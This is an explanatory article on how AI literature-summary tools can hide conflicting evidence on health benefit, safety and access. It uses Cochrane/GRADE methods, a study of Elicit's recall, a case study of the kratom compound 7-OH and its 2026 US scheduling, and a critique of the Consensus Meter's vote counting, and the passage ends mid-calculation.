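# How AI literature summaries can hide conflicting evidence on benefit, safety and access in health

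## How evidence reviews keep benefit, safety and access apart

An AI literature summary is a short account of published research written by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. People ask for these summaries about medicines, supplements, operations and diets, and some companies build tools that write them for doctors. The summary is often a paragraph or less, but the research behind it may include dozens of studies that measured different things in different people and did not all agree.

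Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) use compression stockings on long flights as a model case in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, part of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research. Among low-risk travellers, about 10 in 1,000 got a clot in a deep vein without stockings and about 1 in 1,000 with them, but these clots caused no symptoms. None of the 2,821 people in the nine studies got a deep-vein clot with symptoms or a clot in the lung, and nobody died. Simply answering "yes" when asked whether stockings prevent clots is therefore misleading, because the studies suggest that symptomatic clots, lung clots and deaths are rare but cannot show whether stockings prevent them.

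Only four of the nine studies reported properly on side effects, and the travellers in those four had no complaints. In a footnote, Schünemann and colleagues add that stockings that are too tight could cut into the skin and even raise the risk of a clot. They also note there that price and availability vary.

Those few facts include three kinds of claim. A benefit claim is that a treatment improves some outcome, for some people, by some amount, such as nine fewer symptomless clots per 1,000 low-risk travellers. A safety claim concerns the harms a treatment can cause, how often, and to whom. An access claim concerns who can or should be able to get the treatment, including questions of legality, cost, insurance coverage and supply. A flat summary gives one overall verdict and leaves out disagreements, or differences between outcomes, that would matter to a decision. "Yes" is a flat summary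 of the stocking studies. This matters little because stockings are a minor purchase, but a flat summary of the evidence on a heart drug or an operation can cause serious harm.

### From a question to a table of results

Before language models existed, medicine already had a method for this problem in the systematic review, which follows a stated protocol for finding, judging and combining all the relevant studies on a question. Reviewers start by splitting the question into four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. In the stockings example, the population is people on flights of more than six hours, the intervention is compression stockings, the comparison is no stockings, and the outcomes include clots, swelling, death and side effects.

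Cochrane reviewers choose a review's outcomes while planning it, and they are supposed to choose the ones that matter to patients, including undesirable effects. The main table lists at most seven outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues also tell reviewers to keep an important outcome in the table even when no study has data on it. Readers can then see from the empty row that nobody measured a harm, which is different from learning that there was none.

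Next the reviewers search several databases, screen titles and abstracts, sometimes thousands of them, and read the papers that pass in full. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results into a weighted average in which larger and more precise studies count for more. According to *From Microfiche to Meta‐Analysis*, a history of literature reviewing, pooling lets trials that are too small to be conclusive on their own contribute to a firmer answer.

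For outcomes that either happen or don't, the pooled result is often a risk ratio: the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. For symptomless clots the risk ratio is 0.10. To turn it into something a traveller can use, reviewers multiply it by the risk the person started with:

risk with treatment = risk without treatment × risk ratio

So 10 per 1,000 × 0.10 = 1 per 1,000. The absolute benefit depends heavily on the starting risk. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.75. It lowers an 80% risk to 60%, a reduction of 20 percentage points, and a 20% risk to 15%, a reduction of 5 points. The treatment cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups, so that figure alone doesn't show how much either group would benefit.

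Sometimes the relative effect itself differs between patients. Cochrane's model table on probiotics, given to children on antibiotics to prevent diarrhoea, has separate rows by age. In children under five, probiotics cut the share with diarrhoea from 22.3% to 8.9%. In older children the share fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the data were also compatible with a small rise. The difference is sharper for surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which helps patients who have symptoms and a severe narrowing, if the surgeon is good, but appears to harm patients who have no symptoms and only a slight narrowing. A single statement about whether the operation works would not be right for both groups, and Schünemann and colleagues suggest giving each its own table.

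Evidence on harms often comes from different studies than evidence on benefits. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, are good at measuring the intended effect and common minor side effects, but they may not report rare events such as suicide attempts. Reviewers often look for those in observational studies, which follow people who got the treatment in ordinary life and who may differ from the people in the trials. The benefit and harm rows of one table can therefore describe different patients and deserve different amounts of trust.

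### How sure the reviewers are

Cochrane's reviewers rate their certainty in the evidence with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization (WHO). They rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are confident that the true effect is close to their estimate, while very low certainty means they think it may well be quite different. Each outcome gets its own grade, so there is no single grade for a whole review.

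A body of randomised trials starts at high and a body of observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off a level, or two for a very serious problem, for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, where flaws in how researchers ran the studies could have distorted the result
- inconsistency, where the studies found widely differing effects and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question
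- imprecision, where there were too few people or events to pin the effect down
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Reviewers can also raise a grade, mostly when observational studies show a large effect. The evidence for bicycle helmets reaches moderate certainty this way, without randomised trials.

Inconsistency is the entry to watch in an AI summary, because that is where reviewers record disagreement between the studies they pooled. In the probiotics table, across five studies, probiotics shortened diarrhoea lasting about four days by an average of 0.6 days. The individual estimates varied considerably, and the reviewers graded the result low partly for that reason. Anyone who repeats the 0.6 without the grade leaves out the main sign that the studies conflicted.

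In prose, evidence reviews show certainty largely through small words. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, sets out the usual wording: a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, the effects are "very uncertain". An editor cutting for length would strike "probably" and "may" first, which would make moderate- or low-certainty evidence read as high-certainty.

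The grades are still judgements. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, two people could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. GRADE provides a record of the reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can see which judgement they dispute.

High-certainty evidence is scarce. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, took a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews from 2008 to 2021. They found 1,567 interventions that had a GRADE rating and had been compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. For 158 of these, about 1 in 10, the evidence on the first-listed main outcome was of high certainty. Of the 1,567, 87 (5.6%) also had a statistically significant benefit and a favourable verdict from the reviewers.

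There was even less evidence on harm. The reviews quantified harms for only 577 of the 1,567 interventions, and the evidence on harm was of high certainty for 33 of those. Of the 577, 127 showed a statistically significant harm. Drugs accounted for about three-quarters of the interventions with harm figures, so the reviews usually had no such figures for exercise programmes, diets and talking therapies.

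If the title of that study is cut off at "not effective", it becomes a claim that most treatments fail, which Howick and colleagues did not find. They write that many interventions may be beneficial but that very few have high-quality evidence behind them. They also acknowledge that GRADE may be too strict, that they relied on the reviewers' own ratings, and that Cochrane's topics may not represent medicine as a whole, since researchers seldom retest treatments with dramatic effects. About 42% of the interventions had at least one outcome of high or moderate certainty. Still, if nine in ten main results are in some doubt, a summary tool that answers every health question with the same confidence will overstate most of those results.

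### Where access comes in

A doctor, a patient or an insurer cannot decide what to do from this alone. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) describes the frameworks that the GRADE group developed for that step. A panel records a judgement on each of a list of criteria, with the evidence for it. The panel considers the size of the desirable and undesirable effects, how certain the evidence is, how much patients value the outcomes, and whether the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones. It also considers cost, whether the treatment is acceptable to those concerned and feasible to provide, and, for decisions about whole populations, how it would affect health equity.

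A pooled effect cannot show whether people can get a drug, because the trials behind it measure what happens to people who were offered it. The risk ratio is the same whether a month's supply costs $5 or $5,000, and whether or not the drug is legal where the reader lives. Reviewers can include cost as an outcome, but they report it in a separate row, and it does not change the medical result.

The weight given to access criteria depends on who is deciding. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) treats benefits, harms, certainty and patients' values as the primary considerations. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary for an individual patient and matter most from a population perspective. In Alonso-Coello and colleagues' table of criteria, an individual considers whether the benefit justifies the out-of-pocket cost, while a panel deciding for a population also considers the total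 cost and how certain that estimate is.

Clinical recommendations and coverage decisions also have different possible outcomes. A clinical recommendation can be strong or weak. An insurer can refuse to pay, pay only within a research study, negotiate the price first, restrict payment to certain patients, or cover the treatment in full. Restricted coverage is a budgetary and legal status, which may or may not reflect doubt about the medicine.

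Alonso-Coello and colleagues illustrate the framework with bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval in 2012. Their example adapts an early, interim WHO recommendation that the panel meant to revise by 2015, so it is not a guide to current treatment. The drug cleared the bacteria from more patients' samples, but deaths were also more common among those taking it, by 10 per 100 patients (uncertainty range 0 to 89). The panel could not agree on how the benefits and harms balanced, so it voted. Ten members judged that the benefits outweighed the harms, four judged the reverse, and two abstained.

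The WHO panel conditionally recommended the new TB drug for adults with few other options, with very low confidence in the estimates. It noted separately that costs and local regulation might limit wider use. "WHO backs new TB drug" and "New TB drug linked to more deaths" would both have been accurate headlines, but a patient with an ordinary resistant infection would not have learned from either that the panel thought such patients were unlikely to accept the risk.

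### A worked example with invented numbers

The drug and figures in this example are invented. Suppose a review has pooled trials of a tablet that prevents heart attacks in adults at raised risk, and one in ten patients has had a stomach ulcer. The figures below are per 1,000 people in the named group over five years.

| Invented outcome | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference | Certainty |
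|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, all patients | 80 | 60 | 20 fewer | High |
| Serious bleeding, all patients | 10 | 15 | 5 more | Moderate |
| Serious bleeding, patients with a past ulcer | 28 | 60 | 32 more | Low |
| Serious bleeding, everyone else | 8 | 10 | 2 more | Moderate |
| Coverage (an insurer's rule, not a trial result) | | Paid for only after a first heart attack, to limit spending | | |

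This is a good trade for most patients, who have 20 fewer heart attacks and 2 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people. Patients with a past ulcer have 20 fewer heart attacks but 32 extra bleeds per 1,000, so whether the trade is good for them depends on a value judgement about how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack. The average obscures this difference. In a typical group of 1,000 patients, there are 5 extra bleeds, and about 3 of them occur among the 100 patients with a past ulcer.

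A flat endorsement drawn from the table might read: "Yes. High-certainty evidence shows that this drug prevents heart attacks." A fact-checker would pass it, but it omits the bleeding risk, and so the one group of patients who may lose more than they gain. It also omits the size of the benefit. Of every 1,000 people who take the tablet for five years, 980 have the same result on heart attacks as they would have had without it. And it doesn't mention that the insurer won't pay for the drug for someone who has never had a heart attack.

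A summary could also give only a warning: "Caution is advised. The drug raises the risk of serious bleeding by 50%, and insurers restrict its use." This is true, since 15 is 50% more than 10. But it omits the heart attacks the drug prevents, the high certainty of that evidence, and the fact that the added risk is 2 in 1,000 for nine patients in ten. It also mentions the insurers' rule alongside a side effect, as if they had restricted the drug because it was dangerous. A reader can't tell from this summary that the rule is meant to control costs.

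The two answers point a patient in opposite directions, but a reader who checked each sentence would find no errors in either, because the fault is in which evidence was selected.

### Where an AI tool can lose information

Most AI literature tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and a language model then answers from them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists literature search and summary among the tasks language models now do, alone or as one step in longer automated projects. The process has roughly four steps: the tool searches a collection of papers, ranks the results, reads the top-ranked papers, and writes the answer. Information can be lost at each step, and the loss can't be seen at the next one.

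Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, measured how many of the studies in four existing evidence reviews Elicit would find when it searched and screened the literature. Elicit is a commercial research assistant that searches a database of more than 126 million papers. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave its paid review mode the questions behind the four reviews, two of which were Golder's own. Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and drew up screening criteria, which Lau and Golder corrected where necessary. It then scored each paper against the criteria and set its own cut-off.

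On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original human searches. For a question about the harms of vaping in young people, it found 27.6%. However, a much larger share of its results was relevant, and across the four topics it found 11 eligible studies that the human searchers had missed.

Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications in the original reviews. It excluded 34 of those at screening, often because it could not establish some detail, such as the participants' age range. One study of breast reconstruction met every criterion but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and inclusion required a score above 4.8. The other 91 never reached the top 500 papers. Of these, 76 were in the underlying database, so the tool's search or ranking left them out. Lau and Golder describe this selection of 500 as less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary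 database search. A user would see a list of relevant papers with no indication that others were missing.

These figures describe one product in early 2025, on four topics, and Lau and Golder expected it to improve. They are a poor guide to how much a tool misses at the end of 2026, but are more useful for deciding where to check for omissions.

Evidence on access is also harder to find, because a database of research papers holds trials and reviews but may hold little about what an insurer pays for this year or how a state classifies a substance. A tool that searches only papers can give a full answer on benefit and nothing on access. Users who aren't told about the gap may assume there is no access problem.

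Lau and Golder did not test the later steps, but the structure of a review shows how evidence could be lost in them. A tool that reads only abstracts sees only the results chosen for the abstract, so it misses a harm reported only in a table in the full text. A tool that reads the full text still has to match each number to the right outcome and patients. When it then writes a brief summary, it could leave out the evidence grade, the word "may", subgroup results and outcomes with no data. Some tools also count how many papers answer yes and how many answer no, a practice known as vote counting, which gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, strong one.

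A summary can be short without hiding conflicting evidence. Every systematic review condenses its evidence, and a table with seven rows leaves out most of what the studies measured. Evidence-to-Decision frameworks open with short key messages that link to the tables and the full review, because panels have trouble using large sets of documents that come without summaries. Guyatt reserves strong recommendations for cases where the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and in those cases a one-line yes serves the reader well. Adding marginal objections to such an answer would create false balance, in which two positions look comparably supported although the evidence clearly favours one.

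A fair test of a summary is whether the person asking would choose differently after learning what it left out. One for the invented drug can pass in about fifty words: it prevents about 20 heart attacks per 1,000 people over five years and causes about 5 serious bleeds; people who have had a stomach ulcer bleed far more often and may be better off without it; the insurer pays only after a first heart attack. This version omits the number of trials, which would change few patients' minds, and the grades for the bleeding figures, which might change some. A stricter editor would restore the grades.

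The test is harder to apply when the writer does not know who is asking, as is usual for an AI tool. A plain "yes" about flight stockings is enough for most passengers. But a passenger with varicose veins would want to know that in one of the nine studies, four people developed clots in varicose veins near the knee, where the top edge of the stocking pressed on them.

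## 7-OH: a kratom compound with disputed benefits, risks and legal status

7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) is a compound from the kratom tree that acts on the same brain receptors as morphine. American gas stations, smoke shops and websites have sold it without a prescription as tablets, gummies and drinks. In a 2026 blog post, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used it as an example of how AI summaries hide scientific disagreement. According to the post, one AI-generated summary called 7-OH a "gas station opioid", described it as many times as potent as morphine and warned of serious overdose risks. Cato objected that readers could reasonably conclude from this that the science was settled.

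The post reports one AI answer, so it can't show how often AI tools make this kind of mistake. It doesn't name the system or include the question or the full answer. Cato adds that several popular systems often give remarkably confident descriptions of 7-OH, but offers no count. Cato also opposes having regulators referee scientific disputes, and it reminds policymakers considering bans that "today's controversy may become tomorrow's accepted therapy". The complaint could still be right, and there is enough public evidence on 7-OH to check it.

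### Leaf and concentrate

Kratom grows in Southeast Asia, where people chew the leaves or brew them into tea. It acts as a stimulant at low doses and a sedative at higher ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), a legal briefing for the US Congress. The main active compound in the leaf is mitragynine. The leaf contains very little 7-OH, generally less than 2% of its alkaloids, the group of plant chemicals to which both compounds belong.

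Manufacturers make 7-OH by oxidising mitragynine. *From kratom to 7-hydroxymitragynine*, a review of the market for these products, lists chewable tablets, shots, gummies, syrups and nasal sprays. It cites a web audit from late 2024 and early 2025 that found 304 products containing 7-OH or the closely related compound mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI). More than 80% contained 7-OH only, and more than a third carried health claims.

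The conversion matters because 7-OH binds more tightly than mitragynine to the mu-opioid receptor, through which morphine relieves pain and slows breathing. A forensic toxicology paper, *Quantification of kratom alkaloids mitragynine, 7-hydroxy mitragynine, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, and dihydro-7-hydroxy mitragynine*, reports that 7-OH is at least ten times as potent as mitragynine.

Studies of "kratom" may therefore be poor evidence about a 7-OH tablet, a problem GRADE reviewers would call indirectness. Generations of leaf chewing don't show that the tablet is safe, and an overdose on tablets is weak evidence about the tea's risks. An AI answer that uses "kratom" and "7-OH" interchangeably loses this distinction, whatever it concludes.

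### Benefit: many testimonies, few trials

The case that 7-OH helps people rests mostly on users' own accounts. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, asked for public comments on how much 7-OH a product should contain before federal drug controls apply. It received nearly 30,000 comments. The journalist Green (2026) reported in *7-OH ban could lead people to something far more dangerous* that many came from people who say they take 7-OH for chronic pain and don't know how they would get by without it.

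The many comments describing relief are a good reason to run a trial, but they can't replace one. They have no comparison group, and people who got nothing from 7-OH had less reason to write in. Daily opioid use also makes such reports harder to interpret, since a person may feel better after each dose partly because it ends the withdrawal from the last.

According to the background section of *Methadone, Buprenorphine, and Clonidine Attenuate Mitragynine Withdrawal in Rats*, people have also used kratom to treat their own opioid withdrawal and as a substitute for heroin and morphine. But that literature is about the leaf and mitragynine, so it doesn't show whether someone who switches from heroin to concentrated 7-OH ends up better off. The answer probably depends on dose.

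Formal testing has barely begun. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), HHS said an FDA review found no approved or investigational drug applications for the concentrated products. Companies normally file an investigational application before testing a new drug on patients in the United States. The Congressional Research Service concludes that more research would be needed to establish whether kratom or its derivatives are safe and effective as medicines.

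When the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced its plan to restrict 7-OH, it cited a finding by HHS that the synthetic form has "no accepted medical use". That phrase is a legal category, and a drug can fall into it because nobody has done the trials. A reader could easily misread it as a finding that 7-OH doesn't relieve pain. A Cochrane table would probably show little or no evidence on pain relief in humans.

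### Safety: what the receptor studies and death reports can show

Opioids kill mainly by slowing breathing until it stops. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal research agency, says 7-OH has been found to cause the slow, shallow breathing of a life-threatening overdose, but kratom leaf and mitragynine have not. The institute also says that naloxone, the standard opioid antidote, can reverse this effect, and that the effects of mitragynine and 7-OH "only partially compare" to those of heroin or oxycodone.

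The comparison with morphine has weaker support. Cato traces the claim that 7-OH is many times more potent than morphine to older studies in animals and tissue. Potency is the amount of a drug needed to produce a given effect, and a result from a strip of tissue doesn't show how much of a swallowed tablet reaches a person's brain. Cato also cites a 2021 study of human opioid receptors, and work by Kruegel and colleagues, which found that 7-OH activates these receptors differently from conventional opioids. These are good reasons to doubt any single figure for how much more potent 7-OH is than morphine, but they don't show that it is weaker than morphine in people or that it is safe.

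Potency alone is also a poor measure of danger, since a small dose of a potent drug can have the same effect as a large dose of a weak one. A buyer would learn more from the number of milligrams in the tablet.

Two similar statements in the literature make the morphine claim easy to get wrong. The tenfold figure in the forensic paper compares 7-OH with mitragynine. In July 2026, the DEA described pain-relieving effects more potent than morphine for MGPI and two synthetic relatives, MGM-15 and MGM-16. A language model that attached either statement to the wrong compound would produce something close to the sentence Cato quoted. Too little of the answer is public to tell whether that happened.

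Dependence is less disputed than the tone of the debate suggests. The Virginia Department of Health's *DEA to Temporarily Schedule 7-OH* warns that 7-OH can be addictive and that users may have withdrawal symptoms such as restlessness, body aches and cold sweats. Green, who argues against a ban, also says that people who lose their supply could go into opioid withdrawal. Cato lists dependence among the legitimate concerns.

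The deaths are harder to interpret. The DEA's order cites 169 reports to the FDA's monitoring system from 2023 to October 2026, EconoTimes reports. Of these, 154 were serious and 21 involved a death. The order does not establish that 7-OH alone caused every death. Health authorities in Los Angeles County confirmed three deaths linked to concentrated products. Cato argues that fatal overdoses appear to be uncommon and that reported deaths often involve several substances.

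Finding other drugs in the blood doesn't rule out 7-OH as a cause, however. *Is kratom contributing to deaths in polypharmacy cases?*, a review of cases involving more than one substance, describes a 29-year-old who took 190 mg of 7-OH while drunk and went into cardiopulmonary arrest. Rescuers performed CPR for ten minutes and gave two intravenous doses of naloxone, which brought a prompt and complete response. Because naloxone doesn't reverse alcohol, the review treats the recovery as strong evidence that an opioid had stopped the patient's breathing. The alcohol may well have made it worse.

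A positive blood test for 7-OH after death also doesn't by itself prove that the person took a 7-OH product, because the body turns some mitragynine into 7-OH.

Reports to poison centres rose from 593 in all of 2025 to 901 in the first half of 2026, according to Diaz (2026), in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*. Some of that rise could come from wider use, and some from callers and staff who have learned the name. Older figures are little help because poison centres' kratom reports don't reliably separate leaf from concentrate. Nobody can calculate a risk per user from any of these counts without knowing how many people take 7-OH, and Green's "possibly millions" is about as precise as the estimates get. The descriptions "serious overdose risks" and "uncommon" are therefore not based on a known rate.

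### Access: the law in December 2026

Before 2026, 7-OH was not a federally controlled drug, but it was not clearly legal to sell either. The FDA considers kratom an unapproved new dietary ingredient and an unsafe food additive, and says companies may not market it as a drug, a supplement or a food additive. In June 2025, it sent warning letters to seven companies over 7-OH products. On July 29, 2025, it recommended that the DEA place 7-OH in Schedule I, according to the law firm Venable's note *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025). Schedule I is the strictest of the five lists in the Controlled Substances Act, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

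In 2016, the DEA announced that it would put both mitragynine and 7-OH in Schedule I, then withdrew the plan after numerous comments. Its 2026 plan covers 7-OH and MGPI but not mitragynine or the natural leaf. The new controls are due to take effect on December 9, 2026, and last two years, with a possible one-year extension.

According to *DEA sets temporary Schedule I controls for concentrated 7-OH products* (2026), the controls apply to a product that meets either of two tests. The first is that it contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH and MGPI combined per gram of solid or millilitre of liquid. The second is that it contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine, by weight, as 7-OH and MGPI.

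A hypothetical 3-gram gummy with 2 mg of 7-OH and no MGPI has about 0.67 mg of 7-OH per gram, which is below the concentration limit. But unless it also contained at least 200 mg of mitragynine, it would fail the ratio test and be a Schedule I substance. The ratio test prevents manufacturers from avoiding the rule by diluting a product. The Justice Department has warned that falling below the limits does not prove a product is safe, lawful or approved.

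The change is severe for products above the limits. A Schedule I substance is legal to make, dispense or possess only within federally approved research, so doctors cannot prescribe it. The DEA had no milder emergency option, because its temporary scheduling power covers only Schedule I, not the schedules that allow prescriptions. Short answers rarely include this detail, but it changes what the schedule implies. Schedule I also includes LSD, so "Schedule I, like heroin" is legally correct but misleading as a ranking of danger.

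Some states have stricter rules than federal law. Kansas put both kratom and 7-OH in its Schedule I on July 1, 2026, according to Weakley's report for a Kansas City television station, *DEA files intent to temporarily move 7-OH, 3 related substances* (2026). Connecticut also lists both in Schedule I and bans them from stores, according to the Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on November 23 that sets separate sales limits, including a cap per serving, starting on February 21, 2027. The statement "Kratom leaf is not a controlled substance" is therefore true under federal law but false in Kansas.

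### Who wants restriction, and why

The DEA (2026) bases its case on 7-OH's abuse potential and lack of an accepted medical use. Attorney General Todd Blanche also objected in October to where the products are sold, saying, "Dangerous, addictive opioids do not belong behind convenience store counters." Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has complained about packages that look like candy.

Part of the kratom lobby agrees. The American Kratom Association (2026), an advocacy group, backed the DEA's plan in July and called on states to remove 7-OH products immediately. It benefits if the public sees the leaf and the concentrate as different products. In August it went to court to keep the controls on MGPI from applying to leaf products that contain only incidental traces. A summary that sorted the parties into "regulators" and "the kratom industry" would hide the association's support for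 the DEA's plan.

Opponents of a ban worry first about the people who already depend on 7-OH. Green fears that users who lose it will turn to street opioids, which would be more dangerous. Cato focuses more on the medical uses a ban might prevent, since medicine now uses many substances that people once dismissed or feared.

Besides street opioids, the alternatives include methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors already use to treat opioid addiction. Both eased mitragynine withdrawal in the rat study. It is unclear whether they would work as well for people coming off concentrated 7-OH, or whether those people could get an appointment.

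### Testing the AI warning

The phrase "gas station opioid" is more accurate than Cato implies. 7-OH activates opioid receptors, naloxone reverses its effect on breathing, and gas stations sell it. In *Kratom and 7-OH can feel like 'a miracle.'*, a piece for the American broadcaster NPR, Carlson (2026) lists gas stations among the places where the products are widely available. The phrase is loaded, but it accurately describes the concentrate, though it would be a much less fair description of the leaf.

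The claim that 7-OH is "many times more potent than morphine" is based on experiments in animals and tissue, not people, and an accurate summary would include that detail. Cato has found an error that this kind of summary invites, which is reporting a finding without the conditions of the experiment.

The warning of "serious overdose risks" is partly right. The effect on breathing, the near-fatal case and the deaths in Los Angeles County support a warning that concentrated 7-OH can kill, particularly with alcohol or other sedating drugs, but they don't show how often it does. Cato's reply that fatal overdoses are uncommon doesn't really conflict with the warning, because a rare event can still be a serious risk. The warning would have been more useful with the dose, the role of other drugs, and the fact that naloxone works.

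Regulators and toxicologists were not responding to Cato in the statements described here, but their findings address part of its complaint because the disagreement is narrower than the blog post suggests. The risks of dependence and slowed breathing are reasonably well supported. The size of the overdose risk, the comparison with morphine and the benefit for pain remain uncertain. Presenting all these points as equally unsettled would be false balance.

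Cato attributes the error to AI systems often defaulting to whichever interpretation is most common in their training data. That is plausible, but the post reports no test of it. A tool that searches the web before it answers might write the same paragraph because it would find plenty of official warnings about 7-OH and no large trial to weigh against them.

### How a safety claim settles the access question

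In the summary Cato quoted, "gas station" describes where people can buy the drug, but next to "opioid" and "overdose" it reads as an argument that they shouldn't be able to. A reader comes away with an opinion on access, even though the summary contains no recommendation for a ban and no evidence about access.

The missing evidence is about what users would do next. Let p be the share of current users who would switch to street opioids after a ban. Among those current users, the ban reduces deaths only if

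p × risk on street opioids + (1 − p) × risk for everyone else < risk on 7-OH

In an example with invented figures, 7-OH kills 1 in 10,000 users a year, street opioids would kill 20 in 10,000, and users who stop face no added risk. A ban then causes more deaths than it prevents among current users if more than 5% of them switch to street opioids. If 7-OH kills 5 in 10,000, that threshold rises to 25%. The safety evidence therefore matters a great deal, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a ban would save lives.

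The sum also leaves out people who would start taking 7-OH if shops kept selling it, so a ban that harms some current users could still save lives overall. People who agree about the drug's toxicity could still disagree about the law, because they may differ on how to weigh current users against potential new ones and how much to count pain relief that no trial has measured. A panel using an Evidence-to-Decision framework would record these value judgements.

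An answer key for scoring AI answers on access would need a place and a date for every entry. In July 2026 the DEA planned to control leaf with more than 0.05% 7-OH, and processed products with more than 0.05% or more than 1 mg per item. The December order replaced those limits with 0.1% for solids and added the ratio test. The Congressional Research Service's briefing is still one of the clearest accounts, but it has the July figures, so an AI tool that quoted it accurately would give the wrong limit.

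## The Consensus Meter: counting papers for and against

A reader of the AI answer on 7-OH had no way to tell how many studies agreed with it. Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, partly solves this problem. For a yes-or-no question, it can display a coloured bar called the Consensus Meter, which shows the percentage of papers classed as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". Readers can see disagreement at a glance, but they may also be tempted to assume that the most common answer is correct.

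Consensus dates from 2022. OpenAI, whose model it runs on, reported in a customer story, *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025), that more than 8 million people were using it by October 2025. By then Consensus had signed up the Mayo Clinic's medical library and launched a Medical Mode for practitioners, so some of the users who see the meter's bar treat patients.

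### From a question to a coloured bar

Consensus first searches an index of more than 200 million papers, matching both the user's words and their meaning. It then re-ranks the top 1,500 or so results, according to *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, a guide by a librarian at Singapore Management University (Tay, 2025). The ranking takes into account how well a paper fits the question, how often other papers cite it, how recent it is and the reputation of its journal. Consensus then summarises up to 10 papers in Quick mode, 20 in Pro and 50 in Deep.

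In one Deep search, 20 queries and a citation search produced 1,047 hits. Consensus dropped 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract, and another 141 for low relevance. It then chose 50 of the remaining 573. A user can see the queries and these counts, but not how Consensus chose the final 50. In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay asks what happens if the critical paper was ranked 51st.

Next, Consensus tags each paper with one of the four labels. Clarkson University's July 2026 tip sheet, *Some tips on using Consensus*, lists the same four labels as the older guides. For most paywalled papers, Consensus can use only the title and abstract.

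The bar shows each label's share of the papers, and every paper counts once, whatever its size or quality. A details panel adds some signs of quality for each label: average publication year, journal rank, citation counts, and the number of "tier-one" studies (randomised trials, systematic reviews, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies). Some papers also carry a tag for a "rigorous" or "very rigorous" journal, based on an index by SciScore (2022) that scores journals on practices such as blinding and randomisation. The tag describes the journal, and Tay points out that even the most rigorous journals publish weak studies and some that they later retract.

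There is little independent evidence on how well this works. Apata, Kwok and Lee (2025), in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research*, searched 210 databases in December 2024 and found five eligible studies, none of which had compared Consensus with other search tools. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online collection of such research, lists one study that reported high precision on a tissue-engineering query and warns against generalising from it. Precision is the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, so that result doesn't show whether Consensus labels papers correctly.

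### Chess and school performance

In a Deep search, Tay asked, "Does chess training causally improve academic performance in children?" The meter counted 17 papers.

| Label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 41% |
| Possibly | 2 | 12% |
| Mixed | 4 | 24% |
| No | 4 | 24% |

"Yes" is the largest group, but whether it has a majority depends on how the reader interprets "possibly". Counting "possibly" as a weak yes brings the total to 9 of 17 papers, or 53%, while counting it as "we don't know" leaves 41%.

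The details panel is more informative than the bar. None of the seven "yes" papers was tier-one, and the tier-one studies were among the more negative results. Tay takes this to mean that the better evidence tends to be negative and that chess training probably doesn't raise school performance.

The pattern matters more because the question included the word "causally". If the design labels are right, the seven "yes" papers used the designs least able to show cause, since none was a randomised trial or combined results from such trials. Children who take up chess may already differ from their classmates, perhaps in ability or in how closely their parents follow their schooling, and researchers who don't assign chess at random can mistake that difference for an effect of the game.

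Tay's inference is still rough, because a language model assigns the design labels and sometimes gets them wrong, and a randomised trial can be badly run. But if the inference is right, the bar on its own creates false balance by showing an open dispute with "yes" ahead.

### Why reviewers gave up counting votes

The meter is a form of vote counting, which systematic reviewers largely abandoned decades ago, according to Tay. It gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effect. Tay compares two studies that both count as a yes, one with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and the other with 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person does better than 54% of untreated people in the first study and 79% in the second. The effect in the first study might be too small to justify treatment.

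Vote counting can also miss a real effect, and adding more studies can make this worse. Suppose a treatment works, but the trials are small, so each has only a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Ten research groups run independent trials. For a majority to detect the effect, at least six must succeed, and the chance of that is

P(6 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10

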